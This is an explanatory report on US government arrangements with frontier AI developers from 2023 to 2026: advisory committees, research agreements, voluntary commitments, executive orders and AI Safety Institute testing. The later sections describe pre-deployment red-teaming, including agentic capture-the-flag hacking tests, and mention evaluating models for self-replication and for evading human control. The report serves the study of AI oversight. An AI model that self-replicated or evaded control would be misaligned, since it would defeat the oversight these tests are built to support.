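# Public-private advisory structures for AI safety and security in the United States, 2023 to 2026

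## The legal forms an agency can use to work with companies

Since 2023 the United States government has dealt with the makers of advanced AI mostly by agreement. Companies have signed public pledges at the White House, sat on advisory boards, let government testers examine unreleased models and helped to write technical standards. In 2026 the government added a classified testing framework and a White House accord. Most of these arrangements concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the fear that such a model could help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon. (An executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, so some of the newer official names carry that phrase.)

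Agencies rely on cooperation because no federal statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills, all still proposals. One would require federal approval before release, which they think would formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, voluntary arrangements can come close to licensing in practice, though they remain far from it in law.

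Agencies also have a practical reason to work with companies. To find out what a model can do, an agency needs access to it, and the model and its training data are on the developer's servers. Most of the people who understand the model work for the developer or one of a few rivals.

Suppose that Northfield, a fictional company, has finished training a model and plans to release it in two months. A federal agency wants to find out before the release whether the model can write working attacks on the software that runs power stations. This kind of test is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The agency cannot demand one, and what it can get by asking depends on the legal form it chooses.

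### Advisory committees

The agency could invite Northfield's chief scientist, some academics and a few managers from electricity companies to join a committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, or FACA, would normally apply. Its current text is the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022). The act covers nearly any board, panel, council or task force that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. It does not cover groups made up wholly of federal employees, or committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes.

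Under FACA, a committee cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter with the agency head and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. The charter sets out the committee's objectives, duties, expected costs and number of meetings. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", though agencies differ in how they approach this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. A federal official must approve each meeting in advance and chair or attend it, and may adjourn it.

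For companies, the act's main burden is its openness requirements. The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let the public attend or file statements. Anyone may inspect the committee's minutes, drafts and working papers, except for material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), such as trade secrets. The agency head can close part of a meeting by giving written reasons from a list set by law, but the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

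Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, a federal advisory committee can only advise, and the president or a federal officer makes every decision. By default, a committee terminates after two years, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Charters* from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees these committees. A president or agency head who created a committee can renew it for two years at a time, so a new administration can let one it dislikes expire.

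In the Northfield case, the agency would get informed opinion on what dangerous hacking ability looks like and how to test for it, but it would not get the model. The chief scientist would have good reason to avoid describing an unreleased product in a meeting with public minutes, and closing the session would only partly help if a competitor's employee were also there.

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (6 U.S.C. § 451) lets the secretary of homeland security create advisory committees and exempt them from FACA. The secretary must still publish a notice announcing each committee, its purpose and its members. Each committee still ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing, which the secretary can do any number of times, for up to two years each time. Outside members who count as special government employees, a category for temporary or part-time service,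 can still receive waivers under the federal conflict-of-interest law.

A fair argument for the exemption is that power companies will not discuss their weak points in public, and a committee that cannot hear about those weak points has little to offer on security. But the exemption also means that outsiders cannot check whose advice the secretary is hearing or whether any members disagreed. The department faced this choice for AI in 2024, when it set up a board on AI safety and security.

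### Cooperative research agreements

The agency could propose a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to examine the model itself. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory and a company can pool staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property for specified research. The company may also contribute money, but the government may not pay the company, and the agreement is not a purchase.

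The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, uses these agreements across its work. The research can take place at NIST, at the company's laboratory or at both, according to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a guidance page last updated in September 2025. Northfield could therefore let federal testers question the model on its own servers without handing over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would most want.

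The statute forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company supplies. The laboratory's director may also withhold joint findings for up to five years, even from FOIA requests, if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company. In 2021, Congress allowed up to thirty years for information, such as nuclear technology, that may take that long to reach the market. In an older set of answers for prospective partners, NIST described withholding findings usually for at most one year, and for up to five in extraordinary cases.

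The template for NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) sets out the working details. Northfield would mark its proprietary documents and share only what the research plan needs, and NIST would use them only for that plan. Before either side published data from the project, the other would have thirty days to check the draft for secrets and unprotected inventions. The template gives neither side the right to remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but embarrassing findings could be hard to separate from secrets. A paper on how the model defeated a particular defence might well reveal something about how Northfield trained it. NIST's promise of confidentiality does not apply where FOIA or another law compels release, and the company accepts that NIST is not liable if that happens.

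Under the template, both sides promise only "reasonable efforts". Either can leave on thirty days' written notice, or at once if the signatories cannot settle a dispute. NIST has no say over the release date, so Northfield could put the model on sale the day after testers found something alarming. The parties can negotiate exceptions in an appendix, so the template is a guide to NIST's starting position, not to the terms of the testing agreements that the Commerce Department has signed with AI developers since 2024. Still, of the legal forms available to the agency, this type of agreement is the one designed to give its staff working access.

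### Voluntary consensus standards

If the testers do get in, they need a way to measure hacking ability that Northfield and its competitors would accept as fair, or each company will dispute its own result. Technical standards serve this purpose. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a White House directive to all agencies, sets federal policy on them. The circular predates the current generation of AI and applies to everything from plumbing to software.

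A standard, in this sense, can be a definition, a performance requirement, a test method or a sampling procedure. An institution's code of ethics does not qualify. A voluntary consensus standard is one that a private body has developed or adopted through a process with particular safeguards:

- interested parties can take part, and can see how the process works;
- no single interest dominates;
- participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts and a fair hearing for objections;
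- there is a route of appeal on procedure;
- the result commands general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use these standards in regulation and purchasing rather than the government's own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to report its reasons through NIST. Where no suitable standard exists, an agency may develop one or ask a standards body to do it.

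"Voluntary" describes how people write the standard, which can later become mandatory. Northfield may ignore a published test method unless an agency writes it into a regulation or a purchase contract. Anyone subject to the regulation or seeking the contract then has to follow it. The agency in the invented case would thus gain a common test method and perhaps, later, leverage as a customer, but it would learn nothing about the model due out in two months. Little in the process is secret, because the definition requires openness, and companies share only what they choose to.

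NIST can bring companies, academics and other agencies together, do measurement research, publish drafts and coordinate how agencies check conformity with standards. It has no power to order a developer to adopt the results or to fine one that refuses. Even if many companies contribute, a guide that NIST writes after collecting comments is not a voluntary consensus standard under the circular unless a qualifying standards body adopts it.

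The weak point for AI is balance among participants. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to consider whether fees and the ways people can participate exclude small firms, public interest groups and the general public. A few companies employ most AI specialists, so a committee could follow every procedural rule and still depend on those companies for its facts.

### Public commitments

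Northfield could make a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company to the government that no statute requires. It is the quickest of these instruments because it needs no charter, research plan or consensus, and the company chooses the wording. Seven developers made such commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026.

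The government cannot sue on such a promise as it could on a contract, but it can act indirectly through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business conduct. Deception requires a material representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026).

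Within days of the first AI pledges, the law firm Kelley Drye made the case for using this power on them. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023) pointed out that the companies had affirmed their promises in public and that several had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already pursued firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring Europeans' data. It also judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary person, so slightly vague wording may not protect a company. State consumer protection laws offer nearly identical powers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the FTC's position that AI companies must honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

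The theory has considerable limits, several of which Kelley Drye conceded. Companies agreed only to what they wanted, and words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" make their commitments hard to break. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have tested the theory less than the number of cases suggests. A promise to show a model to federal testers is made to the government, so the FTC would also have to argue that it mattered to customers.

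The FTC's recent AI work gives little guidance on that point, because neither its settlement with the company Workado nor its proposed policy statement concerns a safety pledge to the government. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, Workado settled allegations that it had made misleading claims about how well its AI product performed, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants existing law to apply to AI as it does elsewhere. The policy statement, proposed in July 2026, covers AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed objectives, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics objected that major providers' representations may not support enforcement even in those cases.

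If Northfield promised the agency early access to a model and then released it without providing that access, the FTC could bring a case, but the outcome would be uncertain. If Northfield skipped the test and advertised the model as government-tested, the case would be easy. If it announced in advance that it was withdrawing the promise, there would probably be no deception to pursue. The company decides how long the commitment lasts, and what it tells the government under the pledge is confidential only as far as another law or agreement protects it.

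### Executive orders

The president could order the agency to evaluate models like Northfield's. An executive order is a written directive that can have the force of law only when it draws on a power from the Constitution or Congress. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that no statute gives presidents general authority to issue such orders. When someone challenges one, courts often turn to Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In Jackson's scheme, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

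An order can therefore require the agency to try to set up a testing programme, but it cannot by itself oblige Northfield to take part. The president would need a statute that reaches private companies to do that, and no statute gives a general power to license frontier models. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stays within this limit. Its opening line cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States without naming any particular act. The order encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require it, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stressed. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* quotes a clause stating that the order's central section must not be read as authorizing mandatory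 licensing.

The protection of Northfield's information depends on the agreement it signs or on other laws, such as those on classified information. An order does not itself create secrecy for a company, and the government normally publishes orders of general legal effect.

A president can also revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from labour policy. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. A research agreement with Northfield would not lapse automatically with the order that prompted it, because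 the authority to sign it comes from Congress, but under NIST's standard terms a new administration could end it with thirty days' notice.

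## The White House commitments and executive order of 2023

By the spring of 2023, the popularity of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had set off a surge of investment in similar tools, according to an Associated Press report on KOIN. In March, more than 1,000 AI and technology experts signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, CFO Dive reported. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. President Joe Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

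The summary the White House (2023) released afterwards lists three main subjects: how open the companies should be about their systems, how to check that they are safe, and how to protect them from attackers. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that senior officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI and wanted commitments from private companies. Seven companies made such commitments on 21 July, eleven weeks after the first meeting.

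### The eight commitments

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Wang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that only the sixth of the eight commitments gives the public a way to see whether a company has kept it. The right-hand column below shows whether an outsider could find out without the company's help, which is a looser test.

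| Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using both staff and independent experts | Partly. Companies can publish results, but nobody outside sees the tests they leave out. |
| 2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments | Barely. Membership of a forum is public, but what members tell each other usually is not. |
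| 3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff | No, unless a theft comes to light. |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example with cash rewards | Yes. A reward scheme works only if people know about it. |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | Yes. Anyone with the detection tool can try it. |
| 6. Publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do, and on their risks | Yes as to whether a report exists, less so as to whether it is complete. |
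| 7. Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | Partly. Papers are public, but "priority" has no measure. |
| 8. Use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI | Partly. Projects are public, but almost any project would count. |

The tests in the first commitment, which the industry calls red-teaming, must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias. Under the third, a company should limit access to model weights to staff who need them for their jobs, and should run a programme to detect insider threats. The fifth does not cover sounds that nobody would mistake for a real person, such as an assistant's default voice, or any AI-written text.

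Under the scope clause, commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The commitments on testing and reporting therefore did not cover products already on sale in July 2023. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each later release. On the second reading, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to publish a report. According to Wang and colleagues, the version for the second group of signatories instead used each company's own most advanced model as the benchmark.

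The administration described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whether a state law would count.

### The signatories

Sixteen companies signed in three rounds:

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
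- **September 2023:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI
- **July 2024:** Apple

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second round of commitments, called them a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that an executive order was coming. It also listed twenty governments the administration had consulted, including Australia and the United Kingdom.

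The second group included Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI, which became known for supplying training data to other developers. All three made essentially the same commitments as OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI is on none of the lists, but it did sign the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

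### The dispute over starting with promises

The best argument for the commitments was speed, since the companies took them on immediately, while the administration was still drafting its executive order. The commitments also needed no vote in Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that they "may well be the strongest possible steps" available in the United States, where party politics so often blocks legislation. The first reason it gave was that the FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers.

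Most outside experts who welcomed the commitments did so on condition that firmer measures would follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Barrett of New York University, quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, liked the emphasis on testing models before release, when companies can still fix any problems. He also wanted Congress to legislate promptly because the commitments were unenforceable.

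Critics mainly complained that a company could do very little and still claim to have complied. The commitments had no deadlines or penalties. O'Brien and Miller noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that some of them call for third-party oversight without detailing who would provide it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC 2023). On the right, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the pledge was "toothless" and would change nothing.

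In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner made the opposite objection, that the commitments were regulation without a law behind them. They doubted that the companies had volunteered at all, and compared them to soldiers who "discover" reasons to volunteer for a dangerous mission. They also cited a Washington Post report in which an unnamed FTC official said that breaking the pledge might count as a deceptive practice.

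Denton and the Hudson Institute pair can both be right, but only about different sentences of the pledge. An FTC lawyer could more easily build a case on a promise to set up a reward scheme for reported flaws than on one to "prioritize research". The pledge's effect therefore depends on what companies did about each commitment, and for more than a year nobody checked this systematically. On the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories to report their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of testing, watermarking and spending on safety research, but rather less evidence of information sharing or public reporting.

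### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues went further and scored all sixteen companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a phrase in the text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has security practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. For questions about a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024.

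Using only public evidence, two team members separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation to justify each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments and in how they apply to each company.

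The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Because both groups had more than fifteen months to act, the paper suggests that the commitments may have been a better fit for the first group's existing business.

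Scores also varied widely between commitments. Watermarking averaged 92.2%, but companies that make no audio or images got full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment. Testing averaged only 35%, and rewards for reported flaws averaged 34.4%. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps them sell those models.

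Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, access to their models. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium that the institute ran, but the study found no evidence that members used it to pass private information to the government. No company met the study's standard for helping citizens understand AI.

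The commitment to secure model weights had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 22.9% in the results and 17% in the abstract. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which received full marks in the detailed tables because it was not known to develop frontier models. Scoring it zero instead lowers the average to 17%. Of the other fifteen companies, ten scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators each, and only Anthropic had publicly indicated that it ran an insider-risk programme.

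These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ considerably from what they did. A company can protect its model weights well and say nothing about it. The paper acknowledges that full transparency about security could undermine security, but notes that each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers. It also argues that silence is a failing, because one stated purpose of the commitments was to earn the public's trust, and the public cannot trust what it cannot check.

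The reply justifies marking companies down for saying nothing, but a zero is not evidence of poor security, and the 17% figure is easy to misquote as if it were. Meta's zero needs particular care because Meta has released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a promise to protect unreleased weights matters only until they are released.

Elsewhere the scoring was generous. The paper gave credit for any constructive step, even where the company also did something that had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The paper also rejected some of the companies' own claims of compliance. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the paper treated publishing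 as a different commitment.

The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the pledge caused any of this behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without it. The scores do show that, well over a year after signing, most companies had not given the public enough information to tell whether they had kept their word. This supports the complaint about vagueness more than it supports Denton's prediction that nothing would change.

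Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. The White House had already tried fitting commitments to companies' roles in 2024, when its commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to reflect their different platforms.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the promised order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it consists of instructions to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely and to start an initiative on measuring harmful abilities. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to take on much of this work. The Department of Energy had to plan facilities for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats.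 The secretary of homeland security had to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which allows advisory committees that are exempt from the usual openness rules. Later sections set up a White House AI Council and required the Department of Health and Human Services to form an AI task force.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to place a duty directly on AI developers. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. It included models with safeguards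 against such uses.

Companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

Until NIST had written its testing guidance, the third item covered the results of any tests a company had chosen to run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reporting rule did not give the government power to approve or delay a release.

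Nobody can list dangerous models before they exist, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the commerce secretary defined something better. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training text. Suppose that Northfield, the fictional company planning a release, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

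6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 60% of the threshold, so Northfield does not have to report. If it doubles the training text to 40 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and it must report.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, from machines in one data centre with fast links between them. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. A leading AI chip of the time could perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. If Northfield had 20,000 chips and got 40% of their theoretical speed, it could train the larger model in about 174 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

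For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason, but presumably a specialised model could be much smaller than a general one and still help someone design a pathogen.

A computing threshold is useful because a company knows before training starts whether it will cross it. But the amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a company can produce a model with the same hacking ability using fewer operations and fall below the threshold. The order allowed for this by requiring the secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, though each update would have had to keep pace with developers' progress.

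The administration had started with promises from AI developers, but the order also began work on binding rules for other industries. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. It also directed officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals.

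In July 2024 agencies reported that they had met every deadline so far, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). This was the administration's own account, and completing a task could mean only publishing a document. The long list of actions included draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute on preventing misuse, new testing facilities at the Department of Energy, pilot projects that used AI to find weaknesses in government software, and more than 200 new AI staff.

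### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. His team had signalled the repeal during the transition over concerns that the order stifled innovation, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. Trump revoked it through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled many of Biden's orders at once and opens by attacking "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". In March he sent Congress formal notice of the revocation, reproduced in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The notice cites the laws on emergency powers, which Biden had used for the planned cloud rules.

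The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies, including the instruction to collect reports from developers. The Defense Production Act remained law, but Commerce no longer had a presidential order to use it for this purpose. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that the question to watch was how the new administration would handle the work agencies had already done. Within days, the president issued another order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January. It told his science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

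The companies' commitments were never part of the order, so revoking it did not cancel them. By their own terms they run until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and the revocation brought in no such regulations. The voluntary commitments therefore outlasted the order's compulsory reporting, which was supposed to build on them. Wang and colleagues published their scores against the commitments in August 2025, seven months after the order was revoked. Remaining a signatory placed little burden on a company, however, because the 2023 text has no procedure for leaving and no renewal date, so a signatory could stop complying without telling anyone. The White House accord of September 2026 is a separate document with its own terms, and signing the 2023 commitments did not bind a company to it.

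## The AI Safety Institute and its first testing agreements, 2023 to early 2025

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, handled the work under Biden's executive order that involved the companies' own models. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in November 2023, during a summit on AI safety in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), the institute would help develop standards for testing models, give researchers places to run tests, and work with its British counterpart. By the end of 2024, AISI had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and examined one model from each before release.

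### A testing body inside a measurement agency

NIST's main work is measurement, and nobody had a settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. The agency also had a track record with the industry. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, listed the voluntary AI guidance that NIST had published since January 2023, beginning with a framework for managing AI risks. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, said at the same meeting that she wanted a government team that could test frontier models directly, starting with abilities that might threaten national security, and would share its findings with the developers.

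Companies were probably more willing to give NIST's staff access because NIST had no power over them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the compulsory reporting rules under Biden's order and had not finished them by July 2024. Without power over companies, however, NIST's institute had to rely on persuasion. Kelly said that month that it would depend on companies showing "what's under the hood", and Communications Daily (2024) noted that it could only encourage them to do so.

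The institute started with little money. In January 2024 four senators asked for $10 million, which they understood NIST would spend on staff, testing environments and joint research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Congress provided "up to $10 million" for that fiscal year, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. That was about 0.6% of NIST's annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, a figure reported in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. In the same year Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) attributes major difficulties in the agency's AI work to that cut.

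Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly as director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi of NIST as chief technology officer. A former staff member told Lawfare that the institute was "slow to come on". Its early recruits included Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and helped invent a widely used method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. By June the institute had offices in Washington and San Francisco. Kelly said her team came from frontier laboratories, universities and government, but did not give its size.

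### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating the models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

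These were the first agreements of their kind between the US government and AI developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (Reuters, 2024) reports that California's legislature was then preparing to vote on a broad AI regulation bill, possibly that same week. The timing may have suited OpenAI and Anthropic if they wanted to show that cooperation could work without a statute, though neither gave that as its reason in the announcement.

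NIST did not include the text of either memorandum in its announcement. It also did not define a "major" model or state how many days of access the testers would get, whether they could examine a version without safeguards, or what would happen if they found something alarming. Northfield, the fictional developer, could not have told from the announcement whether signing meant opening its model to the government two months before release or two days before. The announcement also included no promise to make the results public.

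### The National Security Memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

Eight weeks later, on 24 October, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. In this directive to federal agencies, the White House (2024) made AISI the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers" for voluntary testing before and after release. This spared companies from separate requests by several agencies for the same model. It also gave the institute more standing within government than its budget alone would have given it.

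The memorandum divided the testing according to secrecy and expertise:

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| AISI | Lead unclassified tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models' ability to act autonomously |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Build, within 120 days, a capacity for rapid classified tests of hacking ability |
| Department of Energy | Lead tests of nuclear and radiological risks, with a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model |

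Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would take the findings and recommendations to the developer, which was not required to act on them.

AISI had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It also had to report to the president within 270 days, and then every year, on its findings and whether its methods were adequate. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office.

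On 20 November, AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired, to bring the agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA, ten Energy Department laboratories and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also took part. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint exercises in which staff try to make models do harm.

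A small institute in a measurement agency is unlikely to have its own weapons scientists or to know which hacking techniques foreign governments use. Members of the TRAINS taskforce could supply that expertise, as well as laboratories and computers. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### How the two institutes tested a model

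AISI carried out both of its published 2024 evaluations with the UK institute, which had started this work earlier. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the UK institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world and mentions several pre-deployment tests of its own.

The first joint evaluation covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, compared results with the other and gave the developer its initial findings before release. Later models have far surpassed both, so the results are now of historical interest.

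Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The technical report on Sonnet, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes a simple loop. The testers' software sent the model a task, a list of available tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with its next action, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the result to the record and sent everything back, until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

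Staff first tried this set-up on practice tasks and read through the results for faults that might hold the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a broken tool. A model that fails because of such a fault looks safer than it is. Staff fixed the faults and then ran the full set of tasks.

To test hacking, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. AISI took 40 from public competitions. The UK institute used 47, including 32 private ones that a model was less likely to have seen in training. Its experts graded the difficulty from technical non-expert, through apprentice (one to three years of professional experience), to well-resourced state. A model got ten attempts at each challenge and needed only one success to solve it, which is a sensible rule for studying misuse because an attacker can also keep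 trying.

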